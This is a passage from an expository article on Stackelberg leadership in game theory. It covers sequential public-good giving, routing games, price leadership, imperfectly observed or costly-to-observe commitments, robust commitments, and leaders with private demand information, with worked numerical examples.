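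### Gifts to a public good

*Sequential Contributions to Public Goods* (Varian, 1994) shows that two people supply less of a public good they both enjoy when they give in turn than when they give simultaneously. The leader can commit to giving little, and the follower then makes up only part of the difference.

Let G be the total gift. The keen giver's payoff is 2 ln G minus their own gift, and the other person's is 1.5 ln G minus theirs. The keen giver wants the total to reach 2, where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs, while the other person would stop at 1.5. In simultaneous play, the keen giver therefore gives 2 and the other gives nothing.

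If the keen giver leads, their sensible options are to give 2, as before, or to give nothing, in which case the other person gives 1.5. Any gift between 0 and 1.5 is wasted, because the other person cuts their own gift by the same amount.

| | Simultaneous play | Keen giver leads |
|---|---|---|
| Total gift | 2 | 1.5 |
| Keen giver's payoff | −0.61 | 0.81 |
| Other person's payoff | 1.04 | −0.89 |
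| Sum of payoffs | 0.43 | −0.08 |

Only the differences between payoffs matter here, not their signs. The leader gains 1.42 and the follower loses 1.93. The total gift G was already below 3.5, the level that maximizes the sum of payoffs, and leadership lowers it further.

The leader, who is the keen giver, must be unable to give again. Once the other person has given 1.5, the leader would like to add 0.5. If the other person expected this top-up, they would have no reason to give.

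The harm also depends on who leads and how much the two people's tastes differ. Varian worked out the condition for logarithmic values like these in an earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (1990). The keen giver free rides as leader only if the other person's weight on ln G is more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the keen giver's. Here the ratio is 75%. If it were below 1/e, the keen giver would give 2 whether they led or not. If the less keen person leads, they give nothing and the keen giver gives 2, as in simultaneous play.

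Auctioning the right to move first would prevent the harm in this example. The person who values the good more would pay up to 1.42 to lead instead of follow. The other person would pay up to 1.93, because free riding is worth more when the partner is generous. Varian proved that the person who values the good less always bids more, so that person leads and the total gift stays at 2.

Varian's general result allows more realistic preferences over private spending, requiring only that a richer person would want more of both the public good and private goods. If the leader gave more than its Nash gift, the amount it gives in simultaneous play, the follower would give no more than before. The leader would then be worse off, because its Nash gift was already its best choice against the follower's Nash gift. The leader therefore never gives more than its Nash gift. If it gives less, the follower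 replaces only part of the shortfall, so the total is no higher than in simultaneous play.

The drop in contributions can be large even when the two people are alike. Suppose each has wealth 1 and puts equal weight on the logarithm of the public good and the logarithm of what they keep. If they choose simultaneously, each gives 1/3, for a total of 2/3. If one moves first, the leader gives nothing and the follower gives 1/2, so the total falls by a quarter.

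Commitment does no harm in another of Varian's models, where people commit to subsidies instead of gifts. Each person first names a rate at which they will subsidise the other's gifts, and then both give simultaneously. Subsidising is cheaper than giving, so each keeps raising the rate until the two methods cost the same at the margin. With the values 2 ln G and 1.5 ln G, in the only equilibrium the keen giver pays 4/7 of the other's gifts and the other pays 3/7 of the keen giver's. Together they give the efficient amount, 3.5.

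Fundraisers often open a campaign by announcing a large first gift, which is hard to reconcile with Varian's prediction. Gächter and co-authors have tested that prediction in the laboratory.

### Two firms on two roads

Two transport firms send vehicles between the same two places, and each can split its vehicles between two roads. The delay on the first road equals the amount of traffic on it, and the delay on the second is always 6/5. The first firm controls 3/5 of the traffic and the second controls 2/5. Each wants to minimize the combined delay of its own vehicles. Goldberg and Polpinit (2007) used this network in *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* to show that a leader can raise the total delay.

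If the firms put x₁ and x₂ on the first road, firm i saves xᵢ(1.2 − x₁ − x₂) compared with sending all its traffic by the slower second road. In simultaneous play, each firm puts 0.4 on the first road, where the delay is then 0.8, and the larger firm sends its remaining 0.2 by the second road. If the larger firm leads, it puts all 0.6 of its traffic on the first road. The other firm responds by moving 0.1 to the second road, and the delay on the first road rises to 0.9.

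The leader's cost falls from 0.56 to 0.54, while the follower's rises from 0.32 to 0.39. The total rises from 0.88 to 0.93, a factor of 93/88, or about 1.057. The lowest possible total is 0.84, so having a leader increases the excess over that minimum from 0.04 to 0.09.

The saving xᵢ(1.2 − x₁ − x₂) has the same form as profit in the quantity duopoly and in the one-shop supply chain. If each player's gain in simultaneous play is scaled to 16, leadership affects the players equally in all three models, and only its effect on outsiders differs.

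| | Leader | Follower | Consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firms choosing quantities | +2 | −7 | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Maker leading a shop | +2 | −7 | −3.5 | −8.5 |
| Transport firms sharing a road | +2 | −7 | none | −5 |

Goldberg and Polpinit showed that 93/88 is the worst possible ratio for two firms and two roads when delays are straight-line functions of traffic. For any number of parallel roads with such delays, they proved that the ratio is at most 1.322. In their proof, the leader can split its traffic so that the total delay is as low as possible once the follower has replied. The leader's own delay therefore cannot exceed that total, and a similar argument limits the follower's delay. The true worst case may be well below 1.322, because the bound compares leadership with the lowest possible total, and simultaneous play often produces a higher one.

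Leadership does no harm in their model if every delay is proportional to traffic, with no fixed part. The harm can be greater when delay rises more steeply with traffic. With a delay of f⁴ on one road and a constant 5.67 on the other, they found a ratio of 1.169. In two networks from earlier work, where each firm has a private road besides the shared one, leadership raised the total by less than 1% when both players were large firms.

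The follower in the two-road example loses partly because it is a single firm. A firm with many vehicles on the first road accounts for the delay they cause each other, so it withdraws some of them when the leader adds traffic. If the same vehicles belonged to independent drivers, each would stay on the first road as long as it was faster than the second. The leader could not displace them, so it would return to its Nash choice of 0.4. The drivers' combined delay would be 0.32 instead of 0.39.

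### Drivers who choose one after another

Computer scientists have studied a related model in which each driver must take a single route. They measure inefficiency by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When drivers choose in turn, the sequential price of anarchy replaces the worst Nash equilibrium with the worst subgame perfect equilibrium under the worst order of play.

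One motive for this work was the hope that having players move in turn would rule out bad Nash equilibria, and in the worst case it does for two or three players. The figures below are for games in which each road's cost is a straight-line function of its number of users. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter, 2022) collects most of them.

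| Players | Simultaneous play | Choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.65 |
| Any number | 2.5 | No upper limit |

The last entry comes from *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019). The ratio of total travel time when drivers choose routes in turn to the minimum possible can grow at least in proportion to the square root of n, even when all n drivers have the same start and destination. This refuted an earlier conjecture by de Jong and Uetz, two of the paper's co-authors, that the ratio would stay below 2.5. No Nash equilibrium exceeds 2.5 times the minimum, so in any network where choosing in turn does, it is worse than every Nash equilibrium.

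With two drivers who share a start and a destination, Correa and colleagues found a worst case of 7/5 when the drivers choose in turn and 8/5 when they choose simultaneously. Choosing in turn can still hurt in some of these networks. It does in their example for the 7/5, because the leader takes a detour to block the follower.

In that example, a direct road to the destination costs a lone driver 4. Drivers can instead go through a junction, which they can reach by two roads. One costs a lone driver 1, or 2 each if both drivers use it, and the other costs a lone driver 2. From the junction, a northern and a southern stretch each lead to the destination, and each costs a lone driver 1, or 2 each if both drivers use it. A free link also lets a driver use both stretches in succession.

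If the leader uses only one stretch, the follower can use the other. They share the cheap road to the junction, and each pays 3. If the leader uses both stretches, any route through the junction would cost the follower at least 4, so the follower takes the direct road and pays 4. The leader then has the cheap road to itself and again pays 3. The total is 7, although a total of 5 was possible.

The leader is indifferent between blocking and not blocking, but tiny changes to the costs make it strictly prefer to block. It then gains almost nothing compared with a Nash equilibrium in which each driver's cost is about 3, while the follower's cost rises by about 1. As in the duopoly, the leader would like to revise its choice afterwards, because once the follower is on the direct road, the leader could skip one of the stretches and reduce its cost to 2.

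With the original costs, blocking can leave both drivers worse off than in a Nash equilibrium of simultaneous play. In that equilibrium, one driver takes the lower-cost road to the junction and the other takes the higher-cost road, and their costs are 2 and 3. If the first driver leads and blocks, their costs are 3 and 4. The condition that the follower has a single best reply fails because, when the leader does not block, the follower can reach the junction by either road at a cost of 2. Blocking is worthwhile only if the leader expects the follower to choose the shared road.

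The construction for many drivers also relies on how later players respond. Correa and colleagues gave the drivers a wasteful master plan, and if anyone departs from it, later drivers punish that driver by choosing routes that slow them down. The difficulty was ensuring that punishing never leaves the punisher worse off, since otherwise the threat would not be credible. Correa and colleagues concede that the construction may look unrealistic, and it shows a worst case rather than what to expect in ordinary traffic.

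Groenland and Schäfer, in *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (2018), studied drivers who look only a limited number of moves ahead. According to Correa and colleagues, these results imply that, for a special class of networks, if drivers choose in turn and none ever faces a tie, the outcome is also a Nash equilibrium. The limit of 2.5 then applies again.

Van den Bosse and colleagues extended the two-player results to players who cause different amounts of congestion, such as a lorry and a car. If each bears delay in proportion to the load it adds, the worst case is about 2.04 when they choose simultaneously and 1.5 when they choose in turn. If each simply bears the delay on its route, the figures are about 2.15 and 2. The advantage of taking turns vanishes as one player becomes much larger than the other.

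Outside traffic models, the findings are mixed, as de Jong and Uetz (2019) also note. In a game where n players bid for their preferred public project, the worst Nash equilibrium can be n − 1 times worse than the best outcome, while players who move in turn always reach the best outcome. In games where players try to stay far apart, moving in turn leads to worse outcomes than moving simultaneously under some definitions of the payoffs and better outcomes under others.

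### Price leadership between rivals

A shop cuts its markup when the maker raises its wholesale price, but between rival sellers, the follower responds to a higher price by raising its own. Each seller benefits when the other charges more, so both can gain from having a leader.

In the price duopoly of the previous section, both firms earned more with a leader, but the higher prices cut consumers' gain from 64 to 61.2. This loss is more than twice the firms' combined increase in profit.

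Hamilton and Slutsky proved in 1990 that two firms both prefer having a leader to setting prices simultaneously when each one's best reply rises with the other's price. Pasche (2026), in *Strategically delayed price adjustment in oligopoly and aggregated price dynamics*, argues that the result extends to any number of similar firms, each of which prefers to set its price at a different stage from the others. He uses it to explain why prices respond slowly to changes in cost. In his model, firms can change their prices at any time, but some delay on purpose because the follower earns more than the leader. Macroeconomists usually assume instead that changing a price is costly or that a firm can do so only at certain times. Pasche also cites early studies of the American car industry as evidence that real firms follow price leaders.

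### When a leading producer lowers the total

In the quantity duopoly, leadership raises the combined gain of firms and consumers. This is also true more generally when demand is linear and all firms have the same constant unit cost. Ino and Matsumura (2015), in *Welfare-Improving Effect of a Small Number of Followers in a Stackelberg Model*, credit Daughety with showing in 1990 that, under these conditions, the combined gain is higher with leaders than in the Cournot outcome, however many of the firms lead. The gain is highest when half of the firms lead.

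Levin showed in 1988 that a single leader can lower the combined surplus of consumers and firms if each firm's cost per extra unit rises with its output. Leadership raises total output, which benefits consumers by more than it costs the firms. But the leader also produces more than the followers, which makes production more expensive, because identical firms with rising costs produce any given output most cheaply when they divide it equally.

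Suppose ten firms sell at a price of 1 minus their total output, and it costs a firm x² to produce x units. If all the firms choose their output simultaneously, each produces 1/13, or about 0.077. If one firm chooses first, it produces 0.1 and the others cut back to 0.075 each. Total output rises from 0.769 to 0.775. The leader's profit rises from 0.0118 to 0.0125, while each follower's falls from 0.0118 to 0.0113. Consumers gain 0.00445 but the firms together lose 0.00459, so total surplus falls slightly.

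The total therefore falls by only about 0.03%. With these costs, a single leader lowers the total when there are eight or more firms and raises it when there are fewer, by about 0.8% with two firms. Levin's example shows that leadership can lower the total, but the possible loss here is much smaller than in the supply chain, where the total falls by about a fifth.

Ino and Matsumura found that when all but a few firms lead, total surplus is always higher than in the Cournot outcome, even with rising costs. Each leader expands only slightly, so the firms' outputs stay nearly equal. Joint profit falls, so consumers receive the entire gain. Ino and Matsumura infer that a regulator has more reason to worry about one dominant firm with many followers than about several established firms that expand against a single newcomer.

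Levin's result also requires a fixed number of firms. Ino and Matsumura had shown in 2012 that when followers can enter the market freely, the total is always higher with leaders than without them.

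## What happens when the follower sees the leader's move badly or at a cost

The supply-chain, public-goods and traffic models assume that the follower sees the leader's move exactly and for free. In *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell concluded that even a slight chance of the follower misreading the move eliminates the leader's advantage. Later economists have disputed how widely that conclusion applies, and computer scientists have found a different problem when the leader commits to a lottery that the follower has to estimate.

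### Bagwell's argument

In Bagwell's example, a small version of the quantity duopoly, each firm chooses between S, its Stackelberg equilibrium output, and C, its Cournot output. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from C than from S. The follower does best by matching the leader. In simultaneous play the leader therefore plays C, the follower expects this and also plays C, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its move perfectly, the leader plays S and the follower also plays S, so the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 2.

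Now suppose that the follower receives a signal, s or c, that matches the leader's move 99 times in 100. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play S. In such an equilibrium the follower's expectations would be correct, so it would be sure that the leader had played S. It would treat the signal c as an error and answer S to both signals. But then the leader could switch to C and get 6 instead of 5.

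If the follower expects C, it treats the signal s as an error and always plays C. The leader's best move is then C, as the follower expected. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and it gives the same payoffs as simultaneous play.

The argument is the same whether the follower misreads one move in a million or one in a hundred. If the follower never misread a move, though, the signal c would prove that the leader had played C. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, summarize Bagwell's general result: with one leader and one follower, the pure equilibria under noise have exactly the same outcomes as those of simultaneous play, as long as every signal can follow every action. The result can fail without this condition. If S never produced the signal c, then c would again prove that the leader had played C, and playing S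 for certain would be an equilibrium provided that C produced c at least half the time.

By the same reasoning, the duopoly with price 12 − q₁ − q₂ returns to the Cournot outcome. This kind of noise removes the effects of leadership, including the harm to the follower, and leaves neither firm below its Nash profit.

### An equilibrium with almost full commitment

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on looking only at pure strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg equilibrium when the noise is small. In that equilibrium, the leader nearly always plays S, but plays another move just often enough for the follower to take an unexpected signal seriously.

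Let the error rate be ε and let the leader play S with probability p. The follower gains 1 by matching the leader, whichever move it has made, so it should simply bet on the likelier move. After the signal c, the two possibilities are a misread S, with probability pε, and a correctly read C, with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). They are equally likely when

p = 1 − ε.

If the signal is wrong 1% of the time and the leader plays S 99% of the time, the follower is indifferent between its replies after seeing the signal c. After seeing s, the follower is almost sure the leader has played S, so it answers S.

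The leader must also be willing to randomize. Suppose that the follower answers the signal c with C with probability r, and otherwise with S. A reply of C instead of S costs the leader 2. If the leader plays S, it meets that reply with probability εr and gets 5 − 2εr on average. If it plays C, it gets 6 − 2(1 − ε)r. These are equal when

r = 1/(2 − 4ε),

which is about 0.51 for a 1% error rate. The leader's average payoff is then 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε), or about 4.99.

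A second mixed equilibrium mirrors the first. The leader plays S with probability ε, and the follower answers C to the signal c but mixes its replies to the signal s. With a 1% error rate, the game has these three equilibria:

| How often the leader plays S | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.99 | 2.01 |
| 1% | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| Never | 4 | 4 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of this game for signals of different accuracy. The high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, and at exactly three quarters the leader still gets 4.5. If the signal is right less often than that, but more than half the time, only the Cournot outcome remains, so the leader's advantage disappears suddenly.

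The leader does no worse than Nash in any of these equilibria, because playing C guarantees it at least 4. But both players can do worse if they expect different equilibria. If the leader plays S expecting the follower to trust the signal, and the follower ignores the signal because it expects C, the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1, instead of 4 each.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Van Damme and Hurkens also argued that rational players would choose the equilibrium with high commitment. They adapted a theory of equilibrium selection from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which ranks a game's equilibria by general principles. The chosen equilibrium is better for the leader than for the follower, which gets about half of what it would in the Cournot outcome.

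Players who learn by trial and error may end up at the Cournot equilibrium. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) studied large populations of leaders and followers who gradually move towards strategies that pay better. For a broad class of such processes, the Cournot equilibrium is stable when the follower sees the leader's move with some noise, so a population that starts close enough to the equilibrium ends up there. The set of starting points that lead there does not vanish as the noise shrinks.

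The equilibrium with high commitment is less secure. Under the standard replicator dynamic, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, a population near this equilibrium circles around it without settling. Oechssler and Schlag also studied finite populations where players occasionally pick a strategy at random. They found that when these random choices are rare, play almost always ends up at the Cournot equilibrium if each role has more than 1/ε players, where ε is the error rate. At a 1% error rate, the threshold is 100 players.

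In one process Oechssler and Schlag studied, a few players at a time switch to the best reply to what everyone else is doing. When the noise is small, this process leads to high commitment from almost every starting point. But the players must know exactly how common each strategy is in the other population, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic.

The case for the Cournot equilibrium also has a weakness, since the follower ignores the signal only because it is completely certain of what the leader will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that nobody has such certainty in practice, because there is always some doubt about another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

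In Bagwell's game, a little doubt about the leader's type is enough to rule out the equilibrium in which ordinary leaders always play C. Suppose that 2% of leaders are stubborn and play S whatever their interests, and that the follower cannot recognize them. If all the other leaders played C, 1.98% of all encounters would produce a correct signal s from a stubborn leader, and 0.98% would produce a false s from an ordinary one. The follower should therefore answer s with S. An ordinary leader would then get 4.98 from S and only 4.02 from C, so it would switch to S. In the only remaining equilibrium, leaders as a whole play S 99% of the time and ordinary leaders get 4.99.

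The same calculation works whenever the share of stubborn leaders exceeds the error rate, up to the point where nearly all leaders are stubborn. The lower the error rate, the less doubt it takes to restore the leader's advantage. This largely removes the paradox in Bagwell's result, because a follower that almost never misreads a move would have to be almost certain of its prediction to ignore what it sees. His conclusion is more plausible when errors are common. Huck and Müller's experiment, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

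The results for larger games are less complete. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) covers games with any number of leaders and followers. It proves that, unless the payoffs contain special coincidences, at least one equilibrium outcome under perfect observation is close to an equilibrium outcome under slightly noisy observation. If there are several equilibrium outcomes under perfect observation, some may have no such equilibrium outcome close to them. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) gives an economically natural exception. When a leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price, no mixed equilibrium under noisy observation comes close to the outcome under perfect observation.

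### Paying to look

A follower may be able to see the leader's move perfectly, but only if it pays. For example, a firm might have to commission market research to find out how much a rival is producing. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower that learns the leader's exact move if it pays and nothing otherwise.

In a pure equilibrium, the follower already correctly expects the leader's move, so it gains nothing by observing it and will not pay to do so, however low the price. The leader knows that the follower will not react to its move, so it chooses as it would in simultaneous play. In Bagwell's game, both players therefore play C and get 4. The leader's commitment is still binding, but it does not affect the follower's choice because the follower does not observe it.

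Here too, a mixed equilibrium can preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose that looking reduces the follower's payoff by k, which in Bagwell's game must be at most 1/2, and that the leader plays C with probability k and S otherwise. A follower that doesn't look plays S, which is the wrong move with probability k. Looking would raise its payoff by 1 in those cases, so the expected gain is k, which equals the payoff lost by looking. The follower is therefore willing to look half the time. If the leader plays S, it gets 5 whether or not the follower looks. If it plays C, it gets 4 when the follower looks and 6 when the follower doesn't, which also averages 5.

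The leader therefore keeps its full advantage. The follower gets 2 + k on average, so it does slightly better when the cost of looking is higher, because the leader has to play C more often to make looking worthwhile.

This rescue works in Bagwell's game because the leader has only two widely separated options. *The Fragility of Commitment*, by Morgan and Vardy (2013), studies standard games where firms choose quantities or prices from a continuous range. In these games, a small cost of observing the leader's move returns payoffs to what they would be if nobody could observe it.

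The duopoly shows why randomizing no longer helps. Suppose that the follower looks with probability ℓ, and produces some fixed quantity z when it does not look. The leader's average profit from an output of q₁ is

q₁ × [12 − q₁ − ℓ(12 − q₁)/2 − (1 − ℓ)z].

As a function of q₁, this is a curve with a single peak, so the leader has one best output and no reason to randomize. The follower can work out that output, so it never pays the cost of looking, and both firms produce 4.

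If the leader could produce only whole units, two neighbouring outputs might be equally profitable, and it could randomize between them. But the follower would gain little by finding out which one the leader had chosen. The follower's best replies to the two outputs differ by half a unit, so if it produced midway between them without looking, it would lose only 1/16 of a unit of profit. By comparison, it earns 9 units when it sees the leader's output for free. If looking cost more than 1/16, the leader would lose its advantage.

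Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value if players are somewhat less rational. In a quantal-response equilibrium, for instance, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best. The leader is then never completely predictable, so observing the leader's move becomes worth the cost to the follower.

The leader's advantage also depends on what the follower can observe. Morgan and Vardy's *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* compares two kinds of rivalry for a prize. In a contest, the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader has made, but not how effective it was. The leader's advantage disappears, because the follower can predict the effort and so has no reason to pay to see it. In a tournament, the follower can pay to see how effective the effort was. This depends partly on luck, so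 the follower learns something even if it has predicted the effort correctly. The leader therefore keeps its advantage if the cost of observing is low enough.

*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and perfect precision is too expensive. If the leader is the favourite to win, there is a mixed equilibrium in which it does even better than it would under free and perfect observation. The pure equilibria still have the same outcome as simultaneous play. In this model, when the leader randomizes, false signals appear with the same probabilities as its actual choices, and this special feature may limit how widely the results apply.

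A message that arrives late or never arrives is a separate problem, because the follower may have to act without the option of looking at the leader's move.

### Learning a lottery from a few observations

In Bagwell's and Vardy's models, the leader commits to a single action. A leader that commits to a lottery over actions needs the follower to know the odds, which followers usually have to estimate from experience. For example, someone planning a robbery may watch a patrol for a few weeks and count how often it passes.

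Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied a follower that sees N independent draws from the leader's lottery and plays its best reply to the frequencies it observes. This follower does not know the leader's payoffs, so it cannot deduce what the leader should do. Bagwell's reason for ignoring the evidence therefore does not apply.

The trouble arises because the textbook commitment usually leaves the follower exactly indifferent between two replies. In von Stengel and Zamir's inspection game, for example, the inspector inspects exactly one time in ten. If the other party believes the rate is even slightly lower, it prefers to cheat.

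Suppose the other party watches 25 times before deciding. It will cheat if it has seen two inspections or fewer, since that suggests a rate below one in ten. When the true rate is one in ten, this happens about 54% of the time. The inspector's payoff averages −9.6 when the other party cheats and −0.1 when it complies, or −5.2 overall. This is much worse than the −2 the inspector would get in simultaneous play, even though it has carried out its commitment faithfully. The other party is indifferent between cheating and complying at this rate, so it still gets its Nash payoff of 0.

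Observing for longer does not solve the problem. The other party's estimate gets closer to the true rate, but is still about as likely to fall below one in ten as above. As the number of observations grows, the chance of cheating approaches one half, and the inspector's average payoff approaches −4.85. The payoff would jump to −0.1 only if the other party knew the rate exactly.

Muthukumar and Sahai proved that this happens in any game where the leader has two actions, its textbook commitment is a lottery, and its payoff drops suddenly when the follower switches replies at that point. Once the number of observations is large enough, the leader always gets less than the textbook payoff, and more observations don't close the gap. In one of their examples, the textbook payoff is 1/2 but the leader gets 0, which is also its Nash payoff in that game. The loss is larger in the inspection game because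 cheating hurts the inspector so much.

Sampling errors do not hurt the leader in two kinds of game. If the best commitment is a single action, every observation is the same and the follower cannot misjudge it. In a zero-sum game, the follower's correct reply is the worst one for the leader, so a mistaken reply can only help the leader. Muthukumar and Sahai give a zero-sum example in which the leader gets 1/2 against a follower that knows the odds and 3/4 against one that has seen a single draw. The extra gain shrinks very quickly as the follower sees more draws.

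### Moving the commitment inward

The inspector can remedy this by inspecting more often than one time in ten, so that even an unlucky sample will usually show a rate high enough to deter cheating. The figures below again assume that the other party has watched 25 times.

| True inspection rate | Chance that the other party cheats | Inspector's average payoff | Other party's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
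| 10% | 54% | −5.20 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | −1.08 | −0.98 |
| 33% | 0.4% | −0.36 | −0.09 |
| 50% | Almost zero | −0.50 | Almost zero |

The inspector does best at a rate of about one in three. This requires more inspections than the textbook commitment but still leaves the inspector far better off than in simultaneous play. The other party is now slightly worse off than in simultaneous play, because it sometimes cheats after seeing an unrepresentative sample and is caught more often than it expected. As the number of observations grows, the inspector needs a smaller margin above the textbook rate. With 100 observations, inspecting at a rate of one in five gives it a payoff of about −0.2.

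Muthukumar and Sahai turned this idea into a general method. Each of the follower's replies is best against a certain region of lotteries, and the textbook commitment usually lies at a corner of one of these regions. They move the commitment a short distance into the region. The error in an observed frequency typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so they let the distance shrink slightly more slowly. The follower then almost always gives the intended reply, and the leader's payoff approaches the textbook payoff nearly as fast as 1/√N.

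The method needs enough observations for the follower to form a reasonable estimate, and more when the leader has more actions to mix. It also works less well when the region narrows to a sharp point, because a commitment near the point is close to several boundaries. In some games the region has no interior for the leader to move the commitment into.

Muthukumar and Sahai proved that the leader can gain little by keeping the follower confused when the follower has many observations. No commitment can beat the textbook payoff by more than an amount that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. They also simulated random games in which a defender protects one of five targets and an attacker picks one to attack. On average, the textbook commitment did badly, and the adjusted one did much better even when the attacker had seen many draws.

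### Followers that reply only nearly optimally

Besides sampling error, a follower might reply unexpectedly because it miscalculates or because the leader has misjudged the follower's payoffs. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, cover all these cases by assuming that the follower may choose any action that gives it less than δ below its highest possible payoff. The leader assumes that the follower will choose whichever of these actions is worst for the leader, as Leitmann's cautious leader does with exact best replies.

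The small allowance δ makes the leader safer and ensures that a best commitment always exists. In the inspection game, cheating leaves the other party worse off by at least δ once the inspection rate reaches 0.1 + δ/100, so the inspector chooses that rate. If δ is 1, the inspector inspects 11% of the time and gets −0.11. If δ is 10, it inspects 20% of the time and gets −0.2.

The inspector's loss from caution is therefore proportional to δ. Gan and colleagues proved more generally that the leader's loss is at most proportional to δ when δ is small and the leader can make each of the follower's actions strictly better for the follower than all the others. The leader's payoff then approaches the textbook value as δ shrinks to zero. By contrast, an inspector that keeps to the textbook rate of 10% risks a payoff of −9.6 for any δ above zero.

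A cautious leader isn't guaranteed its Nash payoff if the follower might make large mistakes. If the other party were willing to give up more than 90, it might cheat even when inspected every time. The inspector could then be sure only of its maximin payoff, which is below its Nash payoff.

Muthukumar and Sahai's approach suits a leader who knows how many observations the follower has and wants to maximize its own average payoff. Gan and colleagues' approach suits a leader who knows only a limit on how much the follower might give up, but the leader must prepare for the worst reply within that limit, even if that reply is unlikely. The textbook commitment can be computed efficiently, but Gan and colleagues proved that even closely approximating their robust one is intractable in large games, under standard assumptions.

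A follower can be cautious too, and the leader may then gain from the follower's poor observation. Parsaeefard, van der Schaar and Sharafat (2011), in *Robust Stackelberg game in communication systems*, modelled users who share radio channels and interfere with each other's signals. The followers measure the interference imprecisely and plan for the worst level consistent with their measurements. This makes the leaders better off and the followers worse off than under exact measurement. When the leaders instead lack precise information and plan for the worst, the leaders do worse and the followers do better.

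Caution has a similar effect in the quantity duopoly. Suppose that firm 2 reads firm 1's output correctly, but fears that the true figure could be up to one unit higher and plans for that case. It then produces half a unit less at every reading. Firm 1 takes advantage by producing 6.5 units, and firm 2 responds with 2.25. The leader's profit rises from 18 to 21.1, and the follower's falls from 9 to 7.3. Unlike Bagwell's follower, firm 2 still reacts to every change in what it sees, so the leader keeps its influence, and firm 2's caution makes it even easier for the leader to displace firm 2's output.

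## Leaders with private information and leaders who can bind themselves only in part

A follower may see the leader's move perfectly without knowing the reason for it. If the leader knows more about demand, the follower can treat the leader's output as evidence about demand, and the leader may have to change its output to influence what the follower concludes. Other leaders have no private information but can only rule out some actions, not commit to a single one. In both cases the leader can commit less fully than the theorem on unique replies requires, and it can earn less than its Nash payoff.

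### Output as evidence about demand

*First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) studies a leader that chooses its output after receiving private information about demand. A leader that learns demand is high would like to hide this, because a follower that expects high demand produces more. The leader therefore cuts its output to make demand look weak. The follower still works out the leader's information correctly, but the leader has to cut anyway, because otherwise the follower would think demand was even higher than it is.

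Suppose the price is A − q₁ − q₂, where A is either 12 or 9, and only the leader knows which. If the follower also knew, the leader would produce 6 and earn 18 when A is 12, and produce 4.5 and earn 10.125 when A is 9. But if the follower treats an output of 4.5 as proof that A is 9, a leader that knows A is 12 could also produce 4.5. The follower would then produce 2.25, the price would be 5.25, and the leader would earn 23.6 instead of 18.

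To be believed, a low-demand leader needs an output that a high-demand leader would not want to copy. If an output of q convinces the follower that A is 9, the follower produces (9 − q)/2, and a high-demand leader that copies q earns

q(12 − q − (9 − q)/2) = ½ q(15 − q).

For outputs in the relevant range, this is at most 18 only if q is 3 or less. The low-demand leader therefore cuts its output from 4.5 to 3. The follower also produces 3, the price is 3, and each firm earns 9, the same as it would earn in simultaneous play if both knew that demand was low.

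So the leader's advantage disappears when demand is low, but the leader does not lose on average. When demand is high, it still produces 6 and earns 18. If the two levels are equally likely, it earns 13.5 on average, compared with 12.8 in simultaneous play where only it knows demand. With two possible levels, h (high) and l (low), a low-demand leader can always earn at least the Cournot profit it would get if both firms knew demand was low. A high-demand leader has no incentive to copy the low-demand Cournot output, because doing so would earn it (3h − 4l)²/72 less than its own leadership profit, and this difference is never negative.

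### An average loss for both firms

With a third possible demand level, the output cut at one level makes the cut at the next level larger. Let A be 12, 9 or 7 with equal odds. A leader that knows A is 7 has to choose an output that a leader that knows A is 9 would not want to copy. Copying is more tempting when A is 9 because the leader's own output cut has already reduced its profit to 9. When A is 7, the leader must therefore cut its output to 2. The follower produces 2.5, and the leader earns 5, less than the 5.44 it would earn in simultaneous play if both firms knew that A was 7.

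In the simultaneous game used for comparison below, only firm 1 knows demand, and firm 2 always produces 3.11.

| Profit | A = 12 | A = 9 | A = 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, leading | 18 | 9 | 5 | 10.67 |
| Firm 1, simultaneous play | 19.75 | 8.67 | 3.78 | 10.73 |
| Firm 2, following | 9 | 9 | 6.25 | 8.08 |
| Firm 2, simultaneous play | 13.83 | 9.16 | 6.05 | 9.68 |

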